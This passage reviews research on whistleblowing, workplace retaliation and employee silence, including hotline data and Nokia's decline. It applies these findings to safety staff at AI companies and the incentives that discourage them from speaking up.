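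More witnesses and heavier penalties do not necessarily deter offences. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models offenders who can commit several offences, each with a witness who risks retaliation. If a court adds the accusations together to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, and conviction brings severe punishment, the witnesses' reports can become almost worthless as evidence and offences remain frequent. The result depends on this way of weighing accusations, so it is not an argument against heavy penalties in general.

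### What silence costs

Silencing employees can also endanger the health of coworkers who are not part of the dispute. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that workplace injuries fell substantially where states had made it illegal to fire workers in retaliation. This evidence is harder to dismiss than a survey because it measures injuries rather than opinions. It also qualifies the finding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made no difference. Workers usually know when a machine is dangerous and want it fixed for their own sake, whereas an accountant who discovers fraud has little to gain from reporting it. AI safety staff are in between, since the people most at risk from a faulty model are usually its users.

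The most relevant evidence for companies comes from records of internal hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used data from the largest provider of these hotlines to compare American listed companies by how many reports their staff made. Companies with more reports had fewer legal problems afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the difference between an average company and one well above average, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

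Internal reporting went with slightly fewer lawsuits and much smaller payments. This would surprise many executives, since every report looks like evidence of a problem. But a company has problems whether or not anybody mentions them, and an internal report gives it time to act before a lawyer or regulator does. The larger difference in payments is what we would expect if companies caught the worst faults early.

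The study cannot prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage staff to speak up and treat customers properly. If so, a badly run company would gain little by installing a hotline. A company also can't gain by persuading staff to file more trivial complaints. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a hotline receiving few reports is a good sign.

Nokia suffered losses because staff kept silent, even though there was no wrongdoing to report. For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) interviewed 76 people, including managers, engineers and outside experts, about how the company lost its lead in smartphones between 2005 and 2010. Senior managers feared competitors and investors, and pressed for new products quickly. Middle managers feared their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting,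 and did not tell them how far behind the software was. Senior managers therefore kept setting targets that people below them knew were unrealistic, and put off investing in a better operating system.

The interviews took place after Nokia had failed, so the people interviewed knew the outcome and had a reason to blame others. Apple and Google might have overtaken Nokia even if its managers had been candid. Still, it is plausible that managers who feared for their standing softened bad news of their own accord, without anyone having to be dismissed. At an AI company, the equivalent would be staff describing a safeguard as "nearly ready" because nobody wants to delay the launch.

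### Applying the findings to AI companies

Most of these studies concern fraud, harassment or unsafe workplaces. An inspector can check whether a machine has a guard, and a court can decide whether a hospital billed for treatment it never gave. Disputes at AI companies are often about a lawful product that might become dangerous, with no agreed test of who is right. So managers can more easily reject a warning in good faith, and employees have fewer places to take it. We should expect more honest disagreement than in the fraud cases, and more difficulty telling when the stated reason for a suspension or dismissal is a pretext.

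AI staff also have far more at stake than the workers in the studies of unemployment benefits. A few hundred dollars a week means little to someone with $2 million in unvested shares, so the 36.9% estimate does not apply to them. But if changes in benefits can influence whether factory workers complain, the possible loss of a large share grant should influence whether engineers do.

Research publicised by Columbia Business School concluded that companies often give stock options to ordinary employees to discourage them from publicly reporting accounting violations. AI developers have a more obvious reason to grant shares, since competitors would otherwise hire their researchers, but the shares can still keep staff quiet.

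Dahl and Knepper's results imply, however, that people report more freely when they can find other work, and few employees have had better prospects than AI researchers in 2026. A competitor might even replace the shares they forfeited. An engineer who loses a grant worth $2 million and receives one worth $1.5 million from a new employer is down only $500,000. But this helps only if the new employer is still willing to hire her, and the fraud cases suggest that speaking out often puts employers off. James Bingham's lawyer said that after the Xerox case Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". In AI, at least two former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter now work at Anthropic, so public critics are not necessarily unemployable in the industry.

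These two forces affect different people, so they do not simply cancel out. A researcher whom several companies want, and whose shares have mostly vested, can take the risk of speaking up. A colleague on an employment visa, with a large unvested grant and a specialised job in operations, may have seen the same test result but be unable to take that risk. If a company hears only from its most employable staff, it may be missing what the others know.

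None of the studies compares suspension with dismissal. Dyck and colleagues put employees who were dismissed, pushed out or given lesser duties into a single category, and employers in the Hamburg experiment could dismiss employees but not suspend them. The prediction that suspended employees stay quiet for longer therefore rests on indirect evidence that fear deters people who still have a job to lose from speaking up, and that some people who have suffered retaliation take their concerns outside the organisation.

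A direct comparison of suspension and dismissal would be hard to do well. Companies suspend people they are still investigating and dismiss people they believe they have proof against, so the two groups would differ from the start. Researchers would need employees accused of similar things at similar companies, some of whom were suspended only because local law or company policy required it. They would also need to follow people who never spoke out, and who therefore do not appear in the news.

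Surveys of AI staff could at least establish how common fear is. AIWI's anonymous survey is a start. A more useful one would take a random sample of employees from several companies and, like the ethics survey, cover what they had seen, whether they reported it and what happened next. It should also cover unvested shares. The companies could arrange this themselves, though staff might reasonably worry about who would read their answers.

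OpenAI created something like a natural experiment in May 2024, when it released most of its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. Speaking out became less risky for hundreds of people on the same day, and none of them had chosen the date. Researchers could count public criticism by former OpenAI staff in the year before and the year after, and compare it with criticism by former Google staff over the same period. A larger rise at OpenAI would suggest that the agreements had been suppressing criticism. The comparison would be imperfect, because reporters were calling former OpenAI employees more than former Google employees that month.
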